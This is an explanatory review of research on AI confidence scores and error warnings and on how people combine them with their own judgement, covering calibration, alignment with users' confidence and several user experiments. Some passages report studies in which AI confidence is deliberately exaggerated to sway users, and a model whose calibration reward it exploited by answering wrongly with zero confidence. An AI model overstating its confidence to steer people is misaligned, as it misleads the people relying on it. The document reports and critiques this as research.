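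A less accurate AI can still match a more accurate one within this range. For example, one AI might have an accuracy of 0.66 and an AUROC of 0.65, and another an accuracy of 0.58 and an AUROC of 0.80. For a user who is right 55% of the time, the formula gives a combined accuracy between 67% and 68% with either AI. The second AI's better confidence scores make up for its 8-point lower accuracy, but only if the user knows what the scores mean and makes errors that are independent of the AI's.

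### Do developers have to choose?

More accurate systems usually have better discrimination too. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUROC among 102 versions of open language models on a reading test, and 0.90 among the image classifiers. However, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) compared several GPT models on invented cases of memory loss and found that newer or stronger models did not always discriminate better. Each model had only 108 scored trials, and the main model made just seven errors, so its AUROC of 0.876 is very uncertain.

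Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the expected payoff of a person and an AI working together, instead of the AI's accuracy. On one artificial dataset, a simple classifier lost 16.5 points of accuracy and the payoff rose. On all four real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and hospital deaths, the payoff from actual decisions fell, although the expected payoff usually rose. The expected payoff rises when the AI becomes more confident in a right answer, even if nobody's decision changes. Giving up accuracy to help the user is therefore risky unless developers measure the resulting decisions.

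Training a language model to state its confidence can also reduce its accuracy. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model only for a good Brier score, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. A model can earn a perfect Brier score by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. When they added a large enough reward for right answers, accuracy stayed within about two points of the level reached by training for accuracy alone.

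Training of this kind can improve calibration without improving discrimination, as Wang and colleagues found. When they added a round of fine-tuning beforehand, both improved with no loss of accuracy in the small models they tested.

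## How does a signal's value depend on what the user already knows?

Signal B saves 350 minutes for a user who has no opinion of their own about the 1,000 answers. But most users know something about the subject and notice some errors by themselves. Suppose a user spots and repairs 150 of the 165 errors in B's low-confidence group without spending any extra time. Of the other 850 answers, 50 are still wrong, 35 with a score of 0.95 and 15 with a score of 0.45.

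Without a signal, this user should accept all 850 answers, because the errors would waste 500 minutes and checking everything would take 850. B can't reduce this loss, because its low-confidence group now has 150 unrepaired answers, 15 of them wrong, and checking them would take 150 minutes and save 150.

Signal D is a warning that appears on 100 answers. Of these, 35 are the errors that B misses, and the other 65 are right. D misses 165 of the 200 errors, so its AUROC is only about 0.55, but this user already catches 150 of those 165. Checking the 100 flagged answers takes 100 minutes, and the 15 errors that neither the user nor D catches add another 150. D therefore cuts the total time lost from 500 minutes to 250.

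D is worthless to the user with no opinion. The 900 answers without a warning still include 165 errors, so that user is still best off checking everything.

| | Signal B | Signal D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on all 1,000 answers | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| AUROC on the 850 answers the knowledgeable user would accept | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Minutes saved for the user with no opinion | 350 | 0 |
| Minutes saved for the knowledgeable user | 0 | 250 |

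A test on all 1,000 answers would favour B for both users. Evaluators should therefore also score a signal on the answers its users would have accepted without it, because a different signal may be better on those answers.

Amin and colleagues call the last row the marginal value of information. It is the lowest expected loss the user can achieve with their own knowledge alone, minus the lowest they can achieve with that knowledge and the signal together. They prove that this value can be any multiple, from zero upwards, of the signal's value on its own. It is near zero when an AI summarises an X-ray that an expert has already read.

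For the opposite case, they imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI, using different evidence, each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, the two opinions are very valuable together even though neither has any value alone.

### Measuring what an AI adds to human decisions

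Nobody can list everything a user knows, so a signal's marginal value is hard to calculate directly. Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed inferring it from people's decisions, assuming that any information people use will affect what they decide.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a procedure for measuring this in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. They train one model to predict the outcome from people's decisions alone, and a second to predict it from the decisions and the signal. They then work out the best action under each model's predictions and compare the average payoffs. The difference is what the signal could add for someone who used it perfectly. The method needs records of decisions, signals and outcomes, but nobody has to state their confidence.

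In one study, people judged whether videos were deepfakes, before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In an analysis of the data, the AI's estimates had about 65% of the value of all the recorded information, and people's unaided decisions had about 15%. After people saw the AI's estimates, their decisions still had only about 30%, less than half the value of the estimates alone.

Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment with two AIs that were about equally accurate but differed in what they could add. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices from six features, two of which were disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. The first AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the second used only the four that people understood. Their average errors were 14.3% and 14.5%. By the procedure above, the first could cut people's error by 4.6 percentage points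 and the second by 2.0.

People improved only slightly more with the first AI, by 6.2 points compared with 6.0. The gap was wider, 6.9 against 5.3, when the interface highlighted the features behind the AI's additional information. This was partly because people improved less with the second AI when it had highlights, which may have distracted them when the AI had little to add. These AIs estimated prices rather than predicting errors, but the experiment shows that accuracy alone can't identify the more helpful system. It also shows that when one AI adds more to what people already know than another does, their decisions may improve only slightly more with it.

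### When calibrated scores conflict with the user's judgement

In the simplest version of their model, Li and Steyvers assume that the user is equally confident about every question. Real users are surer of some answers than others, so they have to combine their own varying confidence with the AI's, which also varies.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study users who combine their own confidence with the AI's in a way that seems sensible, called a monotone policy. If such a user accepts an answer at one pair of confidences, they also accept whenever both are at least as high. For example, a doctor who treats a patient when both the doctor and the AI are 70% confident will also treat when both are 80% confident.

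An invented set of 400 answers shows how such a policy can fail. The table gives the number of right answers in each group.

| | User doubtful | User confident | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score 0.80 | 64 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| AI score 0.92 | 98 of 100 | 86 of 100 | 184 of 200 |

The AI's scores are perfectly calibrated. On average, answers are also right more often when the user feels confident about them (91%) than when the user doesn't (81%). But when both the AI and the user are confident, the answer is right only 86% of the time. This could happen if they share popular misconceptions.

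With the usual threshold of 0.90, the best policy is to accept when exactly one of the two is confident and check otherwise, which takes 260 minutes including the time lost to errors. No monotone policy can do this, because a user who accepts confident answers at 0.80 would also have to accept them at 0.92. The best monotone policy accepts everything except the group where both are doubtful, which takes 300 minutes.

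Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many cases like this exist. Some remain even if the AI's score is the true probability given all of the AI's inputs, because the user may have information that the AI lacks. These cases arise because a score can be calibrated on average over all of the user's levels of confidence but miscalibrated within each one.

Later papers sometimes describe the theorem as more general than it is. In a 2025 paper, the same two researchers write that they had found that such a user can decide optimally only if the two confidences are aligned. The theorem shows only that calibrated scores fail in some cases. Even in the table above, a user who loses 5 minutes to an uncaught error has a threshold of 0.80 and should accept everything except the group where both are doubtful. That policy is monotone, so the conflict doesn't harm this user.

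### Human-alignment and multicalibration

A signal is human-aligned if the chance that an answer is right never falls when the AI's confidence or the user's own confidence rises. The table shows two violations. Among the answers the user feels confident about, the share that are right falls from 96% to 86% as the AI's score rises. Among the answers the AI scores at 0.92, the share that are right falls from 98% to 86% as the user's confidence rises. The largest such fall, here 0.12, is called the maximum alignment error.

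Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that some monotone policy is optimal when the signal is perfectly aligned. If the alignment error is at most α, the best monotone policy falls short of the best possible policy by no more than

α × (R + 1.5 × W)

where R is again the gain from accepting a right answer instead of checking it, and W is the gain from checking a wrong one. With R at 1 minute and W at 9, the bound for the table is 0.12 × 14.5, or 1.74 minutes per answer. The actual shortfall is 40 minutes over 400 answers, or 0.1 minutes each. Checking everything takes only 1 minute per answer, so the bound offers no protection here. It becomes useful when the alignment error is much smaller.

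One way to get an aligned signal is multicalibration, which means calibrating the scores within each of several groups as well as overall. Here the groups are the user's levels of confidence. In the table, the AI would replace its score of 0.92 with 0.98 when the user is doubtful and 0.86 when the user is confident. It would replace 0.80 with 0.64 and 0.96, respectively. The user's best policy would then be to accept every answer with a score above 0.90.

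This requires measuring the user's confidence before the AI shows its own. Developers also need past cases at every level of user confidence, including rare levels. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that multicalibration is sufficient for alignment, and they suspect that an algorithm built for alignment alone would need less data.

An aligned signal can still be useless, because alignment makes the information in a signal easier to use but doesn't add any. Signal A gives every answer the same score, so it is aligned with any user whose own confidence is a sound guide. Signal B is aligned with the user who spots 150 errors, because none of the answers this user rejects are right, and 90% of the rest are right at the lower score and 95% at the higher one. Yet neither signal saves this user any time.

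### The card-game experiment

The first evidence from people came from existing data on 471 participants, who made 15,063 predictions across four tasks. They stated their confidence before and after seeing the AI's confidence. Participants with AI advice did better than the AI alone only in the task with the best alignment, which was to name the city in a photograph. But the four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ask readers to treat the result with caution.

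Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment that varied alignment while keeping the task the same (*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, 2025). In it, 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and stated their confidence that it was red. The player then saw the AI's confidence and could revise the guess.

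Three groups of about 100 people used the same AI, whose confidence was calibrated by design, but each group saw different cards. One group saw a fair sample. Another saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's estimate. The least aligned group saw a sample biased the other way, so when a pile had more red cards than the AI estimated, players saw too few red cards. A fourth group saw the same cards as the least aligned group, but with multicalibrated AI scores. The researchers computed these scores using data from another 302 players.

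| Group | Maximum alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Difference exaggerated | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Least aligned | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Least aligned, scores multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The main measure was how often players ended with the better guess for the pile. When their first guess was the worse one, players in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the least aligned group. When their first guess was already the better one, the better-aligned groups kept it 1 or 2 points less often. Ranking the three groups by expected calibration error would have given the wrong order, since the least aligned group had the lowest error.

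The 15-point difference probably isn't the effect described in the theorem. In an appendix to the preprint, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how well the best monotone policy would have done in each group and found little difference. More likely, the biased samples pulled players in the least aligned group towards the AI's own estimate. When those players were wrong, the AI was often wrong too, so it could do little to correct them. If so, the groups differed in the AI's marginal value as much as in alignment.

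The fourth group is a fairer test of changing the signal, because its players saw the same cards as the least aligned group. Multicalibration raised the rate of better final guesses by 2 percentage points both for players whose first guess was the better one and for those whose first guess wasn't, but the evidence was strong for the former and weak for the latter. The researchers also excluded 61 of the 401 players in the four groups because of their answers to attention checks, and they excluded the fewest from the multicalibrated group. So there is good evidence that people can benefit from an aligned signal, but the best estimate of the benefit is small.

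### Learning what to do with two confidences

Alignment may matter more to people who are still learning how to use a signal. If a user has four levels of confidence and the AI gives ten possible scores, there are 40 combinations. Without alignment, the user has to learn the best action for each combination, but with it they only need to learn four thresholds on the AI's score, one for each level of their own confidence.

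In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) measure learning by regret, the total shortfall from the best policy while the user learns. Let H be the number of confidence levels the user has, B the number of scores the AI uses, and T the number of decisions. They prove that, for any way of learning, there are cases where regret grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps regret to about √(H × T × log T), so having more AI scores no longer slows learning.

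They then ran algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. In every task except guessing people's incomes from census data, the algorithms that assumed alignment had less regret than one that did not, although none of the signals was perfectly aligned. In most of the tasks where they had less regret, accuracy still rose with the AI's score at each level of the user's confidence, and this weaker property was enough for the algorithms to do better.

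These results describe algorithms, and people may learn differently. They also assume that the user finds out the truth after every decision, whichever action they took, but many people at work do not.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Users can also go wrong by treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Suppose a user and an AI would each give an answer a 50% chance of being right, but the same textbook page raises both estimates to 80%. A user who treats the AI's confidence as new evidence will multiply odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and get 16 to 1, or 94%. That passes a threshold of 90%, though the actual chance is still 80%.

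This mistake is called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues study it by defining the realised gain from an AI as the marginal value of its information minus a penalty for using that information imperfectly. The penalty is zero for a fully rational user, who therefore never does worse with the AI, but for other users it can exceed the value of the information.

In their model, the user estimates a quantity, and the overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the user already has. If the overlap is below one half, the AI helps even a user with complete correlation neglect, who treats all of the AI's evidence as new. Above one half, a weak AI makes this user's estimates worse. For example, suppose the user's background knowledge and own evidence each have a precision of 1 (precision is the inverse of the variance, so higher is better), and the overlap is 0.67. The user's expected squared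 error is 0.50 alone and 0.51 with an AI whose precision is 0.2. The AI helps only when its precision is above 0.68.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to yes-or-no decisions and tested it on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered exam questions before and after consulting a language model. In the sample of 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people, accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the AI's help.

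The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. By subject, the overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect. The larger problem was that people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In the model, a weak AI would harm a user with that little trust only if the overlap were above about 0.86, far higher than any of these estimates.

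The estimate of underuse may be too high, however. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's information by how often it got each question right over up to 50 attempts, but participants had to judge a single response without seeing that figure. A simulated rule that used the figure raised accuracy with GPT-4o from 85.1% to 87.7%, but with Llama it was 1.4 points less accurate than the participants, who could read the model's reasoning.

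In both papers, the researchers recommend training AIs to supply what people miss, even if this doesn't make the AI more accurate. Signal D is an error-prediction signal that supplies what people miss. Correlation neglect may be a greater danger for other signals and other users, for example when an expert and an AI study the same scan.

### Measuring the user's own confidence

Players in the card game reported their confidence in every round, but most people would find that tedious at work. Reporting it could also use up much of the time that a signal like B saves. Corvelo Benz and colleagues warn that if users report their confidence inaccurately, both the test for alignment and the correction for it may be wrong.

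People also use confidence scales differently. In the experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices gave the probability that a white blood cell was cancerous. Some spread their answers almost evenly over the scale, while others kept to a few numbers near certainty. The paper cites research in which estimating one person's miscalibration often took 100 or more judgments. Developers will therefore usually have to pool data from many users, as the card-game researchers did, and a correction based on the average user may not suit a particular person.

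A signal can also change a user's confidence. The novices practiced with an AI's predictions and were later tested without them. Those who had seen cautious probabilities became less extreme in their own judgments, and their calibration improved. A signal that is aligned with users at launch could therefore become less aligned as they get used to it.

Recording decisions instead of confidence avoids some of these problems, but an average over users can still be misleading. Suppose half of a company's users have no opinion and the other half spot the 150 errors. B then saves an average of 175 minutes per user and D saves 125, although each signal is worthless to half of the users. The company would do better to report results for the two groups separately.

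Even an accurate measure of marginal value depends on the assumption that users will act on the signal. D helps only when a user checks an answer they were about to accept, which they may already feel sure is right. In an exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident beforehand were less likely to adopt an AI's conflicting answer, with the odds falling by about 42% for each point on the confidence scale. The AI in that study gave recommendations rather than warnings, but if users respond to warnings the same way, they may ignore D on the answers where it could help them most.

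## Do people make better decisions when they see confidence scores?

Good confidence scores can improve people's decisions, but the gain is small in most experiments and absent in several. The AI's answer alone often produces most of the improvement, so to isolate the effect of a score, researchers have to compare people who see the answer and a score with people who see only the answer. Many studies also measure trust in the AI or agreement with it, but both can rise while people make as many mistakes as before.

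### Adding a score to the AI's answer

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with 445 people online. Participants read short descriptions of people and chose between two possible answers about each person's income, credit or school results. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of how certain the AI was. Everyone answered 40 questions and found out after each one whether they were right. The AI was right 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the topic.

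The prediction alone raised accuracy considerably, and the uncertainty display raised it a little more. Judging by the test statistics, the second gain was about a quarter the size of the first, and it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The display also made participants' own confidence a better guide to whether they were right, and it didn't slow them down. Only 7 of 148 people with the display and 2 of 150 without it beat the AI.

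The signal was unusually good because the researchers used the true outcomes to check and calibrate it before showing it to anyone, which developers can't do for new cases. But participants had no information that the AI lacked, so they had little chance of correcting its errors. No group saw a poor signal, so the experiment doesn't show that calibration caused the gain.

### When exaggerated confidence helped

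If people react too weakly to accurate confidence scores, exaggerated scores might work better. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using four tasks: identifying a painting's period, identifying the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit comments, and judging people's income from census data.

Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants placed a pointer on a scale that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. A marker then showed the advice, and they could move their pointer. The "AI" was really the average response of earlier participants, which made the advice less confident on hard questions. The advice was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074. The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but never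 told them which answers were right.

| Task | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Accuracy of the advice | Responses changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 52% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 56% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 35% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 48% |

People moved their pointers only about half the time, and they ended up less accurate than the advice in every task. On the paintings, they gained 12 points but would have gained 26 if they had always followed the advice.

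The researchers used these data to model how people take advice. A small neural network predicts whether a person will change their response, based on their first response, the advice, and details such as age and sex. A second network predicts the size of any change. On new participants, the first network had an AUROC above 0.81 for telling changed responses from unchanged ones, and the second explained 73% of the variation in the size of the changes.

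The researchers then looked for a way of rescaling the AI's confidence that would lead to the best final responses according to this model. If c is the AI's confidence in the answer it recommends, the rescaled score is

logit(score shown) = α × logit(c) + β

where α controls how quickly the displayed score rises with the AI's confidence, and β sets a minimum. With α and β both at 1, for example, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and 80% becomes 92%. The best-fitting β was large, so participants saw substantial confidence even when the advice was close to a guess.

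In the main test, the researchers recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated scores. Accuracy improved more with the exaggerated scores in nearly every task. In a follow-up in the United Kingdom, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

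Exaggerating the scores worked by getting more people to act on the advice. It added no information, because rescaling changes neither the recommended answer nor the order of the scores. Vodrahalli and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified user who follows advice only when its confidence score exceeds their own confidence by some margin. If the margin is 10 points, a user who is right 70% of the time, and knows it, will reject advice with an accurate score of 75%, although the advice is more likely to be right. A displayed score of 85% would persuade them. By the same reasoning, scores should be understated for people who follow advice too readily.

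Pushing people towards the advice helps only if the advice is better than their own judgment. In the researchers' simulations, exaggerating the scores added 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate, but only 0.7 when it was 75% accurate. Exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive, so the improvement is net of the extra errors. Participants in these experiments couldn't check answers. If they had been able to, exaggerated scores could have discouraged useful checks, as signal C does for a user who believes it.

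Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their modified AI can mislead people, and say that the method isn't currently suitable for practical use. They also assumed that people would not change how they react to the AI. That assumption is reasonable for 32 questions without feedback, but less so for someone who uses the same system every day.

### Does the benefit of exaggeration last?

Later experiments give reasons to doubt it. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities in photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

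| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People adopted more advice from the overconfident AI, as they did in the earlier study, but this time they gained less accuracy. The two results are compatible if the effect of overconfidence depends on the quality of the advice. This AI was less accurate than any of the four advice sources Vodrahalli and colleagues used, and in their simulations, exaggerating confidence helped less as the advice got worse.

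Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right. Participants also received feedback after each practice question and a summary of the AI's performance. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem. They accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, so their final accuracy did not clearly improve.

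Learning that the scores were exaggerated made people trust the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the calibrated AI did not fall significantly. People received an explicit disclosure and feedback together, so the results can't separate their effects, and the comparison between people with and without them spans two experiments. Still, if users eventually find out that an AI's scores are exaggerated, they may rely on it less than if the scores had been accurate from the start.

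### Raw, calibrated and frequency displays

Recalibrating a signal may not help users much if they don't respond to its value. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous. Participants judged each lesion, saw the AI's judgment, and then gave a final answer, with no feedback. Their first judgments were right 53% of the time and their final answers 67%, while the AI was right on 12 of the 15 cases (80%).

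Some participants saw no score, some saw the AI's raw confidence, and some saw a calibrated version. A fourth group saw the calibrated score as a frequency, for example that in 100 samples like this one, the AI would predict 72 to be benign, of which 51 actually would be. When participants in the frequency group disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to switch to its answer when its confidence was higher. Raw and calibrated percentages had no detectable effect on switching.

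None of the displays reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and participants had started with the right answer, they switched to the wrong one in 44% of cases with no score, 50% with the raw score, 61% with the calibrated score and 57% with the frequency. Each figure comes from only 18 to 24 cases, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The experiment is a weak test of calibration. Recalibration moved the scores by only about 8 points on average, and few people would act differently on a score of 94% than on one of 85%. The frequency format may have worked because it makes differences between scores larger and easier to notice, rather than because it uses frequencies. Its second number is roughly the square of the score, so scores of 70% and 90% become about 49 and 81 cases in 100, and a gap of 20 points becomes one of 32.

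The frequency display did have a useful effect on people's own confidence. When people and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, those who saw no score became 13 points more confident, while those who saw the frequency became slightly less confident. This could matter if confidence determines whether someone seeks a second opinion, but the experiment didn't test that.

### The AI's confidence changes people's own

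Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that an AI's confidence influences people's confidence in their own judgments. Most ways of combining human and AI judgments treat the two confidences as separate evidence. In the study, 270 people predicted incomes from census data in three rounds of 40 questions, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

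In the second round, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's. They answered each question before seeing the AI's response, so they weren't copying its confidence score. Part of the shift persisted in the third round, which had no AI. Their accuracy did not change significantly and averaged 64% over the questions they answered alone.

If a calibrated AI influences someone who is right 64% of the time to become 80% confident, that person is now badly overconfident. If they had started at 95% confidence, moving towards 80% would have improved their calibration. In both cases, as the person's confidence drifts towards the AI's average, it becomes a worse guide to whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.

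Immediate feedback reduced the shift, and the difference between the first and last rounds was no longer statistically significant. No group answered all 120 questions without an AI, so practice could explain some of the change, although the shift appeared when the AI was introduced. Developers who measure users' confidence to align a signal with it should measure it again after people have used the signal for a while.

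### Confidence in language models' answers

Chatbots usually show no score, so users have to guess from the text how reliable an answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, defines two ways in which such guesses fall short of the model's own confidence. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's internal confidence and people's confidence in its answers match its accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well these two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

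For example, an AI's internal confidence could be as informative as signal B, but if all its answers sound equally sure, its readers would know no more about which ones to doubt than users of signal A. According to a summary by UC Irvine (2025), the study found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are, and that changing the models' explanations could help people judge uncertainty and tell right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps concern what people believe, so closing them is only a first step towards better decisions.

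A 2026 experiment measured decisions as well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model that was right on four of them. Participants could follow the links in the answer or search the web before deciding. The experiment had four groups of 48:

- One group saw the answer without any uncertainty information.
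- The output-level group saw a single score for the whole answer.
- The relation-level group saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each.
- The token-level group saw the answer with its least certain words highlighted, based on token probabilities.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% |
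| Output level | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Relation level | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Token level | 73.0% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but highlighting individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. Since half the answers were wrong, the two effects cancelled out. Researchers who measured only agreement could have mistaken this for an improvement.

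People checked less when they saw the relation-level diagram. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They also searched more often when the AI was wrong (34% of questions) than when it was right (16%). A good signal should produce fewer, better-directed checks like these, but participants didn't finish faster or answer more accurately, so there is no sign that they benefited.

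The quality of the scores may explain this result, because language models often give high confidence scores to wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers with especially good scores, so that the displays would reflect how current methods behave. Each group also saw scores from a different method in a different visual design, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail alone caused the effects.

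### How much value goes unused?

Psychologists who study automated aids can calculate how well a person could do with an aid and compare that with how well people actually do. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), students and other adults judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Before each image, an aid gave a verdict and a numerical rating, such as 2.14. The verdicts were right 93% of the time, and participants knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right. They learned the right answer after each image.

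The rating was an excellent error-prediction signal. The statistical model behind the aid implies an AUROC of about 0.90, higher than language models usually reach. When the rating was 2.14, the aid was almost certain to be right, but when it was 0.1, the aid was right only about 57% of the time.

| How the decision is made | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 84% |
| Person with the aid's verdict and rating | 90% |
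| Aid alone | 93% |
| Best possible use of the verdict | 95% |
| Best possible use of the verdict and rating | 96% |

*These are new calculations from the reported error rates and shortfalls in the first experiment, except for the aid's own accuracy.*

People achieved about half the possible improvement, and would have done better by copying the aid every time. A second experiment left out the ratings, and participants again reached about 90%. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that people ignored the ratings entirely, perhaps to save effort. With 36 people analysed in each experiment, a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

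However, the ratings would have added only about 1 point of accuracy, even for a perfect user, because the AI's verdict was already so reliable. Most of the accuracy people lost was from overruling that verdict too often. A confidence score can't do much for someone who gives the AI's answers too little weight, unless seeing it leads them to follow the AI more.

In an experiment with 127 people, *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found that performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People did not increase their reliance on the aid enough in these conditions, where it could have helped most.

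People also use aids poorly in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated this finding in security screening. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed five experiments in which people compared faces with help from a recognition system. The people with this help consistently did worse than the system alone. People seem to combine evidence better with each other than with an aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that pairs of people were substantially more efficient than a person paired with an aid that gave both a verdict and an estimate of its certainty.

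### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once we compare the user's accuracy with the AI's. When the AI is much more accurate than the user, almost anything that makes the user agree with it more often will improve decisions, including exaggerated scores. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people who saw no scores were right 66% of the time, while the AI was right on half the questions. Those users needed help rejecting its wrong answers, so a display that made them agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong, didn't help. A score that helps novices could therefore be useless or harmful to experts, and nearly all of these experiments tested novices.

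Familiarity with statistics is another kind of skill. In the skin-cancer experiment, each one-point increase in self-rated familiarity, on a five-point scale, more than doubled the odds that a participant would switch to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. Participants with more familiarity therefore relied more on the AI, but the result doesn't show that they made better use of the scores.

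Feedback helps people learn what a score means, but it isn't enough by itself. Li and Steyvers's participants got feedback after every trial and achieved about two thirds of the gain from better discrimination. Bartlett and McCarley's participants also got feedback but seem to have gained nothing from the ratings. One possible reason is that Li and Steyvers used a familiar scale from 0 to 100, while a rating such as Bartlett and McCarley's 2.14 has no obvious meaning. Another is that Bartlett and McCarley's participants were right 84% of the time without the aid, so they had less reason to study it.

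The display format has mattered less consistently. In a second experiment with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues found no difference between a needle and a plot of dots, or between a single estimate and a range. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, by Bartlett and McCarley, also found that changing an aid's format did not improve how people used it. The frequency format and the word highlights did change behaviour, but neither reduced errors. Redesigning the display is therefore unlikely to help when people have little reason to use the signal.

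Small incentives don't seem to change much either. In a third experiment, Bartlett and McCarley added points for right answers and penalties for wrong ones, but people used the aid about as inefficiently as before.

High stakes can change what counts as a good decision. In the skin-cancer experiment, participants first called 59% of the lesions cancerous, although only 20% were. Cao and colleagues suggest that participants considered a missed cancer worse than a false alarm. People who had answered "cancer" were also less likely to switch when the AI disagreed. Suppose the AI calls a lesion benign with a calibrated confidence of 72%. Switching to "benign" gives the best chance of being right but leaves a 28% risk of cancer. Someone who would see a doctor at a 10% risk should still see one, even though an experiment that scores only accuracy would usually count this as a mistake.

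## What changes when the score becomes a warning?

With a warning, users don't have to decide whether a confidence score of 0.92 is high or low, because the developer has already picked a threshold and the warning appears on every answer that scores below it. But users see less information, and they all share the same threshold.

### What the cut removes

Signal B loses nothing when a developer turns it into a warning, because it has only two scores to begin with. Most signals have more. Signal E, for example, is a calibrated signal that splits B's 300 riskier answers into two groups:

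| Signal E's score | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.15 | 100 | 15 | 85 |

A warning on every answer below 0.90 covers the same 300 answers, but it doesn't separate the 200 doubtful ones from the 100 that are mostly wrong. This doesn't matter to a user who checks every flagged answer. But a user who only has time for 100 checks would find 85 errors by using the scores, and about 55 by picking flagged answers at random.

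The warning has no value for a user who loses only 1.5 minutes to an uncaught error. This user should check an answer only when the chance of an error is above two thirds, and only 55% of the flagged answers are wrong. With E's scores, the same user can save about 28 minutes by checking the 100 answers rated most likely to be wrong.

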